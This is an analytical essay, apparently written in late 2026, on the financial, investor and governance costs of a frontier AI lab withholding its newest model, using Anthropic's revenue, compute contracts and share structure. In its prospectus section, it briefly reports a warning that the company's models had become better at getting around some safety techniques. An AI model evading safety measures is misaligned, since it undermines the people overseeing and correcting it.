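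Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, when it should have risen if revenue depended heavily on selling the newest model. The slowdown was smaller in dollars. Anthropic added $6.8 billion in quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, or about $6 billion without the price cuts and discounts.

These results disprove the claim that a lab's sales must stall when it withholds its best model. But we can't use them to estimate how much Anthropic would have earned if it had released Mythos in April, because too many other things were affecting its revenue.

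Above all, Anthropic's released models were already strong. PitchBook cites independent programming tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 led at every level of difficulty. Customers who wanted the best coding model therefore had little reason to leave, so the second quarter is evidence only about how well a lab keeps customers when its released models already lead.

Anthropic then faced stronger competition. Mowshowitz thinks its models were weaker in practical use for a while. OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and he says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The dislike of Opus 4.8 is surprising given its lead in the tests, though customers often judge a model by how pleasant and reliable it is to work with. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with Fable's data-retention terms and claims that usage falls seasonally in the third quarter. Any of these could have slowed Anthropic's growth while it was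 selling a better model than before.

A release also takes time to affect revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Much of the growth in the second quarter probably came from businesses that had chosen Claude months earlier and were using it more. The hold may also have done some of its damage only in the third quarter, if businesses comparing suppliers in May chose a competitor.

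The October figures do little to show how much revenue depends on selling the newest model. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic's run rate, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose about 14% in October to $81 billion. The company multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Three months at that pace would amount to growth of about 48%, almost the same as in the third quarter. Anthropic had started selling Fable 5.1 in September, but there is no way to tell how much of October's growth came from it.

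### What a hold might cost

No real case isolates the cost of withholding a model, so any estimate has to rest on stated assumptions. Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue grows by 47% a quarter if it releases its new model but only 10% if it withholds it. The 10% is a pessimistic assumption, given how fast Anthropic grew while it was withholding Mythos.

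After one quarter the lab would have earned $25 billion with the release and $18.7 billion without it, a loss of $6.3 billion. In the second quarter it would earn $36.7 billion with the release and $20.6 billion without it, a further loss of $16.2 billion, which brings the total to about $22.5 billion. The second quarter of withholding costs more than twice as much as the first because the lab also misses the growth that would have built on the first quarter's growth.

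Revenue depends even more on what happens after the lab releases the model. Suppose it does so after two quarters. Customers might return at once and bring revenue back to where it would have been. Growth might instead return to 47% but from a lower level, because the customers the lab lost stay with its rivals. In the worst case, the model is no longer impressive by the time it is released, and growth stays at 10%.

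| Quarter | No hold | Customers return at once | Growth recovers, lost customers stay away | Growth stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (hold) | $25.0bn | $18.7bn | $18.7bn | $18.7bn |
| Second (hold) | $36.7bn | $20.6bn | $20.6bn | $20.6bn |
| Third | $54.0bn | $54.0bn | $30.2bn | $22.6bn |
| Fourth | $79.4bn | $79.4bn | $44.4bn | $24.9bn |
| Revenue lost over the year | – | $22.5bn | $81.1bn | $108.3bn |

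The same six-month hold costs between $22.5 billion and $108.3 billion, depending on what customers do after it ends. Weak contracts let businesses leave without notice, but also let them return just as easily. Switching costs protect the lab at first, since customers who have built its tools into their systems will put up with a short wait. If the hold lasts long enough for them to move to a rival, switching costs will keep them there.

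The large totals also depend on growth that probably can't last. At 47% a quarter, the lab would take in nearly $80 billion a quarter within a year, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. If revenue would otherwise grow 25% a quarter, the lab would lose $8.5 billion during the two quarters of withholding. Its loss for the year would be about $25 billion if growth then recovered and the lost customers stayed away, compared with $81.1 billion in the table.

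A milder effect on customers makes a similar difference. If growth were 47% without a hold and 35% with one, the lab would lose $7.8 billion over the two quarters. That may be closer to what a market leader would face, while the 10% case better suits a lab whose released models are already behind.

These figures are for revenue, some of which the lab would have spent on serving customers. At a 40% gross margin, losing $22.5 billion in sales would mean losing $9 billion in gross profit. But if the lab had take-or-pay contracts for its chips, it would lose much closer to the full $22.5 billion in cash.

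## Can a lab pay for its computing while it holds a model back?

A lab that loses sales while its compute bills stay fixed must cover the shortfall with savings, loans or new investment. Anthropic is the best example for estimating how long a lab can do this, because it had to describe its contracts in detail before selling shares to the public.

### Who borrows to buy the chips

Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab reserves capacity through a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease compute in future years. The supplier often doesn't own the chips yet, so it borrows against the lab's promised payments to pay for chips, buildings and power.

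In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own certain assets and owe the debt on them. The vehicle would buy Google's custom AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The reported aim was to keep the borrowing off Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic would owe rent, which the vehicle would use to repay its lenders.

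The chip company Broadcom took on most of those lenders' risk that Anthropic would stop paying. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could owe the lenders billions of dollars at a time when the chips might be hard to lease to anyone else.

The big cloud companies also build data centers on the basis of these contracts. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of business that Amazon's cloud division has signed but not yet delivered.

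Some of the money Anthropic pays its computing suppliers comes from their own investments in the company. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and now has a contract that will bring it at least $110 billion. When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026).

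The Bank of England warned about such arrangements in late November 2026. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

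Withholding a model does not disrupt this chain as long as the lab keeps paying, because suppliers earn the same whether their chips serve customers or run experiments. If the lab's revenue stalled and lenders began to doubt that it could pay in 2029 or 2030, new data centres would be harder to finance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside money and may deliver capacity late, or never, if they lose it. In a credit crisis, Anthropic might therefore owe less than its contracts suggest, but it would also have fewer chips.

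### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to the amended prospectus it filed on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

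The timing of these payments matters more than their total. Anthropic's heaviest payments begin in late 2027, after the first year, when it has $380.9 billion to pay over the 39 months to the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. The remaining $449.3 billion averages about $30 billion a year over the following 15 years. Payments will probably be higher in the early 2030s than in the 2040s because several of the largest contracts end by 2036.

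Earlier reports gave much lower totals, mainly because they counted fewer contracts. The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September came from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covered six partners. The first public version, filed on 26 October, left the overall total blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz got about $800 billion.

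Anthropic first stated a total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. Rijo points out that this included contracts signed after the end of September. Between the confidential draft and the November filing, the minimum owed to Google also rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the minimum owed to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic filed a further amendment on 17 November, so even $900.9 billion may not be the final figure.

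The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic estimates that $125 billion to $150 billion of that will be for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031.

### Which bills a lab can escape

Anthropic's contracts differ a great deal in how easily it can leave them.

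| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same rule; it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity not yet delivered |
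| Chip leases linked to Broadcom | About $161.2bn, as of the confidential draft | Not reported | Only after a default |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5bn, as of the confidential draft | To 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, and together they oblige Anthropic to pay at least $276.2 billion. Anthropic could leave most of the xAI deal within three months, although it would lose the chips.

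About 24% of the total, or $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, came from agreements that either have termination rights or depend on conditions the parties have yet to meet, such as a supplier raising money, finding a site or getting a permit. But these agreements account for only $4.3 billion, or about 6%, of the payments due in the first 12 months. A lab that got into difficulty would therefore find it hard to reduce its bills quickly, but would have more options in later years.

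Anthropic may also be able to postpone some payments. It pays as suppliers deliver capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is delayed. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule. Suppliers might also agree to defer payments if one of their biggest customers would otherwise collapse, especially since several of them own part of it. But a lab would be unwise to count on this, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell competing models.

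A lab could also resell computing it isn't using, if its contracts allow it. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A company with spare chips could probably have rented them out at a profit then. But the price would fall if several labs had spare chips at once, which is most likely to happen when demand for AI is weak.

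Short-term compute is also the easiest cost to cut. It made up about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion compute bill in the third quarter. A lab that withheld a model and needed fewer chips for customers could let its short-term contracts expire before it had to change its long-term ones.

### The danger of buying a year too early

Dario Amodei explained in his interview with Patel why a lab can go bankrupt even if its forecasts are nearly right. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion a year by the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could prevent bankruptcy.

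A small delay would be enough to cause this. Amodei expected AI to become enormously valuable, but he could not tell whether that would happen in mid-2027 or mid-2028. If a lab bought compute for the earlier date and the revenue came at the later one, it would have to pay for a year of compute it couldn't support. He therefore chose to buy less and risk turning customers away. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects revenue to be higher about nine times in ten.

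Amodei also gave Patel a simple model of a lab's finances. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. It uses the other half for research and makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want less than expected, the lab has more chips for research but makes less money. In his account, profits come mostly from underestimating demand, and losses from overestimating it.

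A lab that withholds a model deliberately creates a shortage of demand. Suppose its revenue in Amodei's example falls by a third, to $100 billion. Serving the remaining customers takes about $33 billion of compute. The lab no longer makes a profit, but it has $67 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. If revenue fell further, the lab would have to draw on its savings to pay for the extra experiments.

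Withholding a strong model for a short time is less risky for a lab than overestimating demand by a similar amount, because the lab can usually start selling the model but cannot create missing demand. This advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, and it may not exist if the lab is withholding the model because it cannot make it safe.

Amodei said he had the impression that some other companies had not worked through these risks. Anthropic is cautious only relative to such companies, since it has now taken on very large commitments of its own and acknowledges in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet them. In November 2026, it could afford the contracts only if sales kept growing or investors provided more money.

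### How long the cash would last

Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September 2026, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz puts the total it had raised at about $141 billion, so it had used up little of its investors' money by then.

The share sale in November nearly doubled this total. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold the shares at $83 each and that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more, which raised the offering from the $81.3 billion first reported to $93.5 billion. A small part of the money went to existing shareholders, and Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion from the private sale, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). This brings Anthropic's total to about $249.5 billion before fees.

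A simple stress test shows how long that would last if sales stopped growing. It rests on these assumptions:

- The test begins on 1 October 2026. Revenue stays at $68 billion a year, four times its level in the third quarter.
- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion under its contracts in the first year and $117.2 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. It spreads the payments evenly and buys no other compute.
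- Everything else, including staff and marketing, costs $22.7 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion for compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for donations leaves about $5.7 billion, which is multiplied by four.
- Suppliers deliver everything on time, and Anthropic cancels nothing.
- Anthropic pays no tax, earns no interest, and neither borrows nor sells more shares.

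In the first year, Anthropic would take in $68 billion and spend $93.4 billion, a shortfall of $25.4 billion. From October 2027 it would spend $139.9 billion a year, and the shortfall would grow to $71.9 billion, or about $6 billion a month.

Without the November share sale, Anthropic would have $106.5 billion left after the first year, which would last almost 18 more months, until March 2029. With the sale, it would have $224.1 billion left and would run out in November 2030, about 20 months later.

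| What happens | Cash runs out without the share sale | Cash runs out with the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at $68bn a year | March 2029 | November 2030 |
| Revenue stays at $68bn, and Anthropic also buys the extra Google chips | November 2028 | December 2029 |
| Revenue drops at once to $51bn a year and stays there | October 2028 | January 2030 |

The second row adds $137.5 billion, the middle of Anthropic's estimate for the extra chips, in equal amounts from 2028 to 2031. The third row shows what would happen if a quarter of the company's sales went to rivals.

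With the share sale, the company in the first row would nearly get through its most expensive years. It would be about $10 billion short at the end of 2030, which is less than the $14.8 billion of unused credit Anthropic had in September 2026. After 2030, its contracted payments would average about $30 billion a year, well below its revenue. But by then many of its chips would be old, and it would need to buy new ones to stay competitive. Lenders might also refuse to renew the credit of a company that had lost money for four years.

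Some of the assumptions are too harsh. A company with $200 billion in the bank would earn several billion dollars a year in interest, and a company with flat sales would cancel whatever commitments it could. In the most favourable case, Anthropic would owe nothing under any agreement with termination rights or unmet conditions, and all the payments it avoided would have been due by the end of 2030. Its contracted payments would then drop to about $53 billion a year after the first year, and it could last until 2031 on the cash it had before the share sale.

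Other assumptions are too generous. A real company would be in trouble long before it ran out of money, because employees would leave and suppliers would probably demand payment in advance. A lab would also be unlikely to go four years without signing another compute contract. The first-year payments alone are about 1.8 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on compute, and the company still expects to need more.

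The result depends most on growth. Suppose revenue grows by 10% a quarter, the pessimistic rate used earlier to estimate what a hold might cost. If other costs stay the same, revenue would exceed spending by the third quarter of 2028, and the company would have used about $21 billion of its savings. If other costs also grew by 10% a quarter, it would need about $48 billion. The $131.9 billion that Anthropic held before the share sale would more than cover either amount.

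In cash terms, Anthropic can therefore afford to withhold a model for six months or a year, provided its other models keep selling. It could even survive a year with no growth, but it could not go on like that indefinitely. From late 2027, it would need about twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to cover its costs. Doubling in a year requires growth of about 20% a quarter, less than half the rate Anthropic achieved that summer.

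Losing a year of growth to a hold would cost Anthropic much less if the hold began in October 2026, and sales then recovered, than if it began in October 2027, when the computing payments rise. By 2028 the company will be much less able to afford a long delay unless its revenue has grown a great deal.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is probably less able than Anthropic to pay for its computing while it holds a model back. Its loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue, and its many free ChatGPT users bring in little or no money, although some may subscribe later.

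OpenAI's commitments are harder to measure because it has not yet sold shares to the public. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Over five years that would average $120 billion a year, close to what Anthropic will owe from late 2027. The two totals cover different periods, and one may include plans OpenAI could still change, so neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion.

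OpenAI expects to share the cost of its best-known data-centre project, the $500 billion Stargate plan, with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, according to the Reuters report that KSL carried. This reduces the amount OpenAI has to raise itself, but it also makes OpenAI's plans depend on several other companies being able to borrow.

Anthropic completed its share sale during a sharp fall in AI stocks, while OpenAI has postponed its own, probably until 2027, according to Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, it could raise $100 billion by selling roughly 8% of the company,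 which is a bearable cost if buyers are willing. But OpenAI would be seeking that money while withholding its most impressive product. Anthropic already has its money and could start holding a model back without seeking more.

### Labs with a parent company

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI do not have to rely on what their models earn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. In the later years of the stress test, Anthropic would lose $71.9 billion a year. Alphabet could cover a loss of that size and still make a profit, but it would exceed Meta's entire profit. Both companies were already spending a large part of their income on data centres.

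Alphabet has a further advantage because it sells cloud computing. If Google DeepMind withheld a model, Google could rent the idle chips to other companies, including Anthropic, which has promised to pay it an average of about $16.5 billion a year until 2033. A standalone lab would need contracts that let it rent out its unused capacity, and it would have to find a tenant. Google can therefore withhold a model at a lower cost than any other frontier lab, at least while customers are competing for chips.

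Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which would continue even if its lab never released another model. But that income has not covered its plans. In October 2026 Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a sale of new shares to pay for AI, according to Radar Digital. Meta could still fund its lab while holding a model back for a long time, but it would be spending new shareholders' money as well as its own profits.

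SpaceX is now one of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic, and the income could help support SpaceX's own AI lab while it withholds a model. But that income is less secure than the money Anthropic owes Google, because Anthropic can cancel most of the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's sales stalled while it was withholding a model of its own, the SpaceX deal would be one of the first large contracts it could cut, and SpaceX would lose a customer just as spare chips became harder to rent out.

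## What do investors expect, and who can overrule them?

Anthropic has enough cash to hold a model back for a year, but most of that cash came from investors who expect the company to grow quickly. If a long delay disappoints them, they can sell their shares or refuse to buy more. They have little other power, because the founders and a trust together choose the whole board.

### How investors price growth

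A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. To value it, investors estimate those profits and discount them, which means treating money as worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 15% a year, $115 due in a year is worth $100 today. Investors use high rates for risky companies because the profits may never come.

Anthropic's amended prospectus put the share count after the November sale at about 13.1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth roughly $1.1 trillion. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If revenue never grew again and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, it would earn $17 billion a year. At a 15% discount rate, all those future profits would be worth about $113 billion today. On these assumptions, about 90% of the price buyers paid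 was for future growth.

Investors could justify the price by expecting, for example, that revenue will reach $450 billion a year after five years, that a quarter of it will be profit, and that the company will then be worth 20 times its annual profit, or $2.25 trillion. Discounted over five years, that is worth $1.12 trillion today. Revenue would have to grow by about 46% a year, roughly as much as Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

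If Anthropic reached the same point a year late, investors would discount the $2.25 trillion over six years instead of five. The company would be worth 13% less today, and an $83 share would fall to about $72.

| What happens | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth arrives on schedule | $1.12tn | – |
| Growth arrives six weeks late | $1.10tn | –1.6% |
| Growth arrives a year late | $0.97tn | –13% |
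| Growth arrives on schedule, but a quarter of sales go to rivals for good | $0.84tn | –25% |
| Growth arrives a year late, and a quarter of sales go to rivals for good | $0.73tn | –35% |

These figures leave out what the company would spend while it waited. They also depend on the discount rate. A year's delay would cost 9% of the company's value at a 10% rate and 17% at a 20% rate.

Holding a model back can also make a company more valuable if it prevents a disaster. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that one of Anthropic's models will cause harm that destroys the company. A six-week delay would pay for itself if it cut that chance to about 8.5%. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so this calculation excludes any harm to the public beyond the company's ruin, and a delay that is worthwhile for everyone else may still lose shareholders money.

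### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors that it might put safety ahead of profit. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders recalled withholding their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis (2026), a professor of corporate law, argues in *Berkeley Law professor* that this caution is also part of what Anthropic sells. Its biggest customers include banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a predictable supplier.

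The prospectus also has about 94 pages on risks. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. The company added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Shareholders and lenders would then bear losses that insurers cover in most other industries.

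None of this obliges Anthropic to withhold anything. Companies list risks in a prospectus mainly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding those risks. The founders' letter helps Anthropic if it wants to hold a model back, because anyone who bought shares after reading it can hardly claim to be surprised. But it would not help a shareholder who wanted to stop a dangerous release.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow its development alone and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. This was more cautious than he had expected from the prospectus, but the company could abandon that caution just as quickly.

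In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic described AI's risks to its shareholders but omitted the risks its products pose to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover those risks. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, but Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts and not the results. Fuller disclosure would better inform outsiders, but it would not give them the power to block a release.

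### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's executives decide whether to release a model, and the board can overrule or replace them. Gadinis cites a July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of traditional corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations must balance it against other interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could defend withholding a model in court, even if doing so cost stockholders money. They could also defend releasing it, since the law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that balance.

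The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the board to this duty. It votes through a single Class T share, which never expires. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to overseeing a company well but is not an AI safety body.

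The trust has less control over Anthropic's board than the company implies when it says the trust elects a majority. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The seventh director casts the deciding vote if the other six split evenly.

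The founders control the other shareholders' three seats through their special Class F share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, which keeps its 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders need this share because their stakes are small. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Public investors buy Class A shares, whose holders generally cannot change the result of any vote. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

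The founders could lose this control in two ways. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so a deadlock would give investors real influence. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

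Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as letting founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. This gives staff some influence in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but no vote on whether to release a model.

Investors have accepted this lack of power before. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That may be because strong companies find it easier to demand these terms, but buyers have had little reason to refuse them. Still, Axios suggested that Anthropic's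 status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

A lower share price makes raising money more expensive. At $106 a share, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by issuing new shares equal to about 3.5% of the company. At half that price, it would have to issue about 7%.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's foundation has more control over its company than Anthropic's trust does, because the foundation appoints every director. In October 2025, while seeking approval for its reorganisation, OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security, and that a safety committee of the foundation would be able to halt a release. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation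 and the company, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI has postponed its initial public offering, so it doesn't yet know how public shareholders would react if it withheld a model. Until it lists, private investors can pressure it by attaching conditions to new funding.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs answer to the management of their parent companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together control about half of Alphabet's. These shareholders could keep a model private against the wishes of every other investor, or order its release against the lab's advice. Neither parent is a public benefit corporation, so its directors would have to justify withholding a model as good for shareholders in the long run. That is usually easy, because courts rarely overturn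 a business decision that directors made carefully and in good faith.

| Who | If a lab's executives want to withhold a model | If they want to release one against advice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Its three directors can object, but need a fourth vote to overrule the executives | Its three directors can oppose the release, but need a fourth vote to stop it |
| Anthropic's founders | A majority of the seven can replace three directors | A majority of the seven can replace three directors |
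| Anthropic's public shareholders | They can sell, or sue over how directors balanced the competing interests | They can sell, or sue if the company misled them |
| OpenAI's foundation | It can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive | Its safety committee can halt the release |
| Alphabet's or Meta's management | It can order the release | It can stop the release or approve it |

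At Anthropic, the people in the first two rows would probably struggle to act against Dario Amodei. He is chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. Both are founders. Stopping a release they both wanted would probably take the votes of all three of the trust's directors and the seventh director, whom the founders can keep off the board. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine management's everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors.

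### How Anthropic's shares moved in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and peaked at $115. On 24 November they fell below the $83 offer price for the first time. They fell as low as $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The low was about 13% below the previous close, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) noted that the cause was not immediately clear.

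On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

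Anthropic's gain on the day of the announcement does not show that investors reward restraint. The Nasdaq index rose only 1.45% that day, so the market as a whole explains little of the gain. But the shares had traded for just six days before the announcement, which is far too short a time to establish their normal daily swings. Those days included the unexplained fall of 24 November. On 27 November, the shares rose 10.98% during a general rally, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), before anyone had announced a delay.

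Investors had other news to react to on 30 November. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%. Some buyers may have taken the discovery as evidence of how capable Anthropic's private models were. 정 also mentions investors who bought because the price had recently been so low. Alphabet rose 7.4%, but it owns part of Anthropic and so benefits when Anthropic's shares rise.

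The size of the gain is another reason to doubt that the delay caused most of it. In the valuation above, a six-week delay lowers the company's value by 1.6%. For a lower risk of disaster to offset that loss and still produce a 16% gain, investors would have had to believe on Friday that Anthropic faced a 15% chance of ruin and on Monday that it faced none. Hardly anyone can have thought a six-week delay would reduce the risk that much.

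The announcement was also a poor test of how investors would react if Anthropic withheld a finished model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training. Customers had not seen the next model, and Anthropic could keep selling its current ones. Investors might respond differently if the company announced that it had a much better model and would not sell it.

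The share sale is better evidence of what investors will tolerate. Anthropic expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but buyers paid $83 after the company published the founders' letter about forgone revenue. They may have approved of the company's caution or assumed it would never cost them much. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

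### Lenders and staff

Unlike shareholders, lenders receive fixed payments, so they gain nothing if a new model doubles a lab's profits, but they can lose heavily if the lab collapses. A lender should therefore be content for a lab to withhold a model as long as the lab can comfortably pay what it owes. If repayment starts to look doubtful, the lender may press for a release sooner than a shareholder would. Lenders cannot vote on the decision, but they can refuse to renew a loan or demand a higher interest rate.

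Anthropic's staff have a lot of money tied to its share price. Bot Mutiny counted about 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees typically receive if they stay, and another 1.77 billion options to buy shares. The stock units alone were worth about $88 billion at the closing price on 24 November and $114 billion on 30 November. If withholding its best model lowers a lab's share price, the lab may have to offer staff more shares or cash to make up for the fall, or lose them to rivals.

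Employees can push for a release without caring about the money. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team before resigning. If employees believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He came to worry about how strong a case people needed to make for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. He is one former employee and had already lost confidence in the company when he left, but the pressure he describes does not depend on employees owning shares.

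OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have in November 2023, after the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft offered them jobs, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

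A lab can also lose staff over a release, and those who leave may criticize it publicly. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

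## When does a model cost too much to serve?

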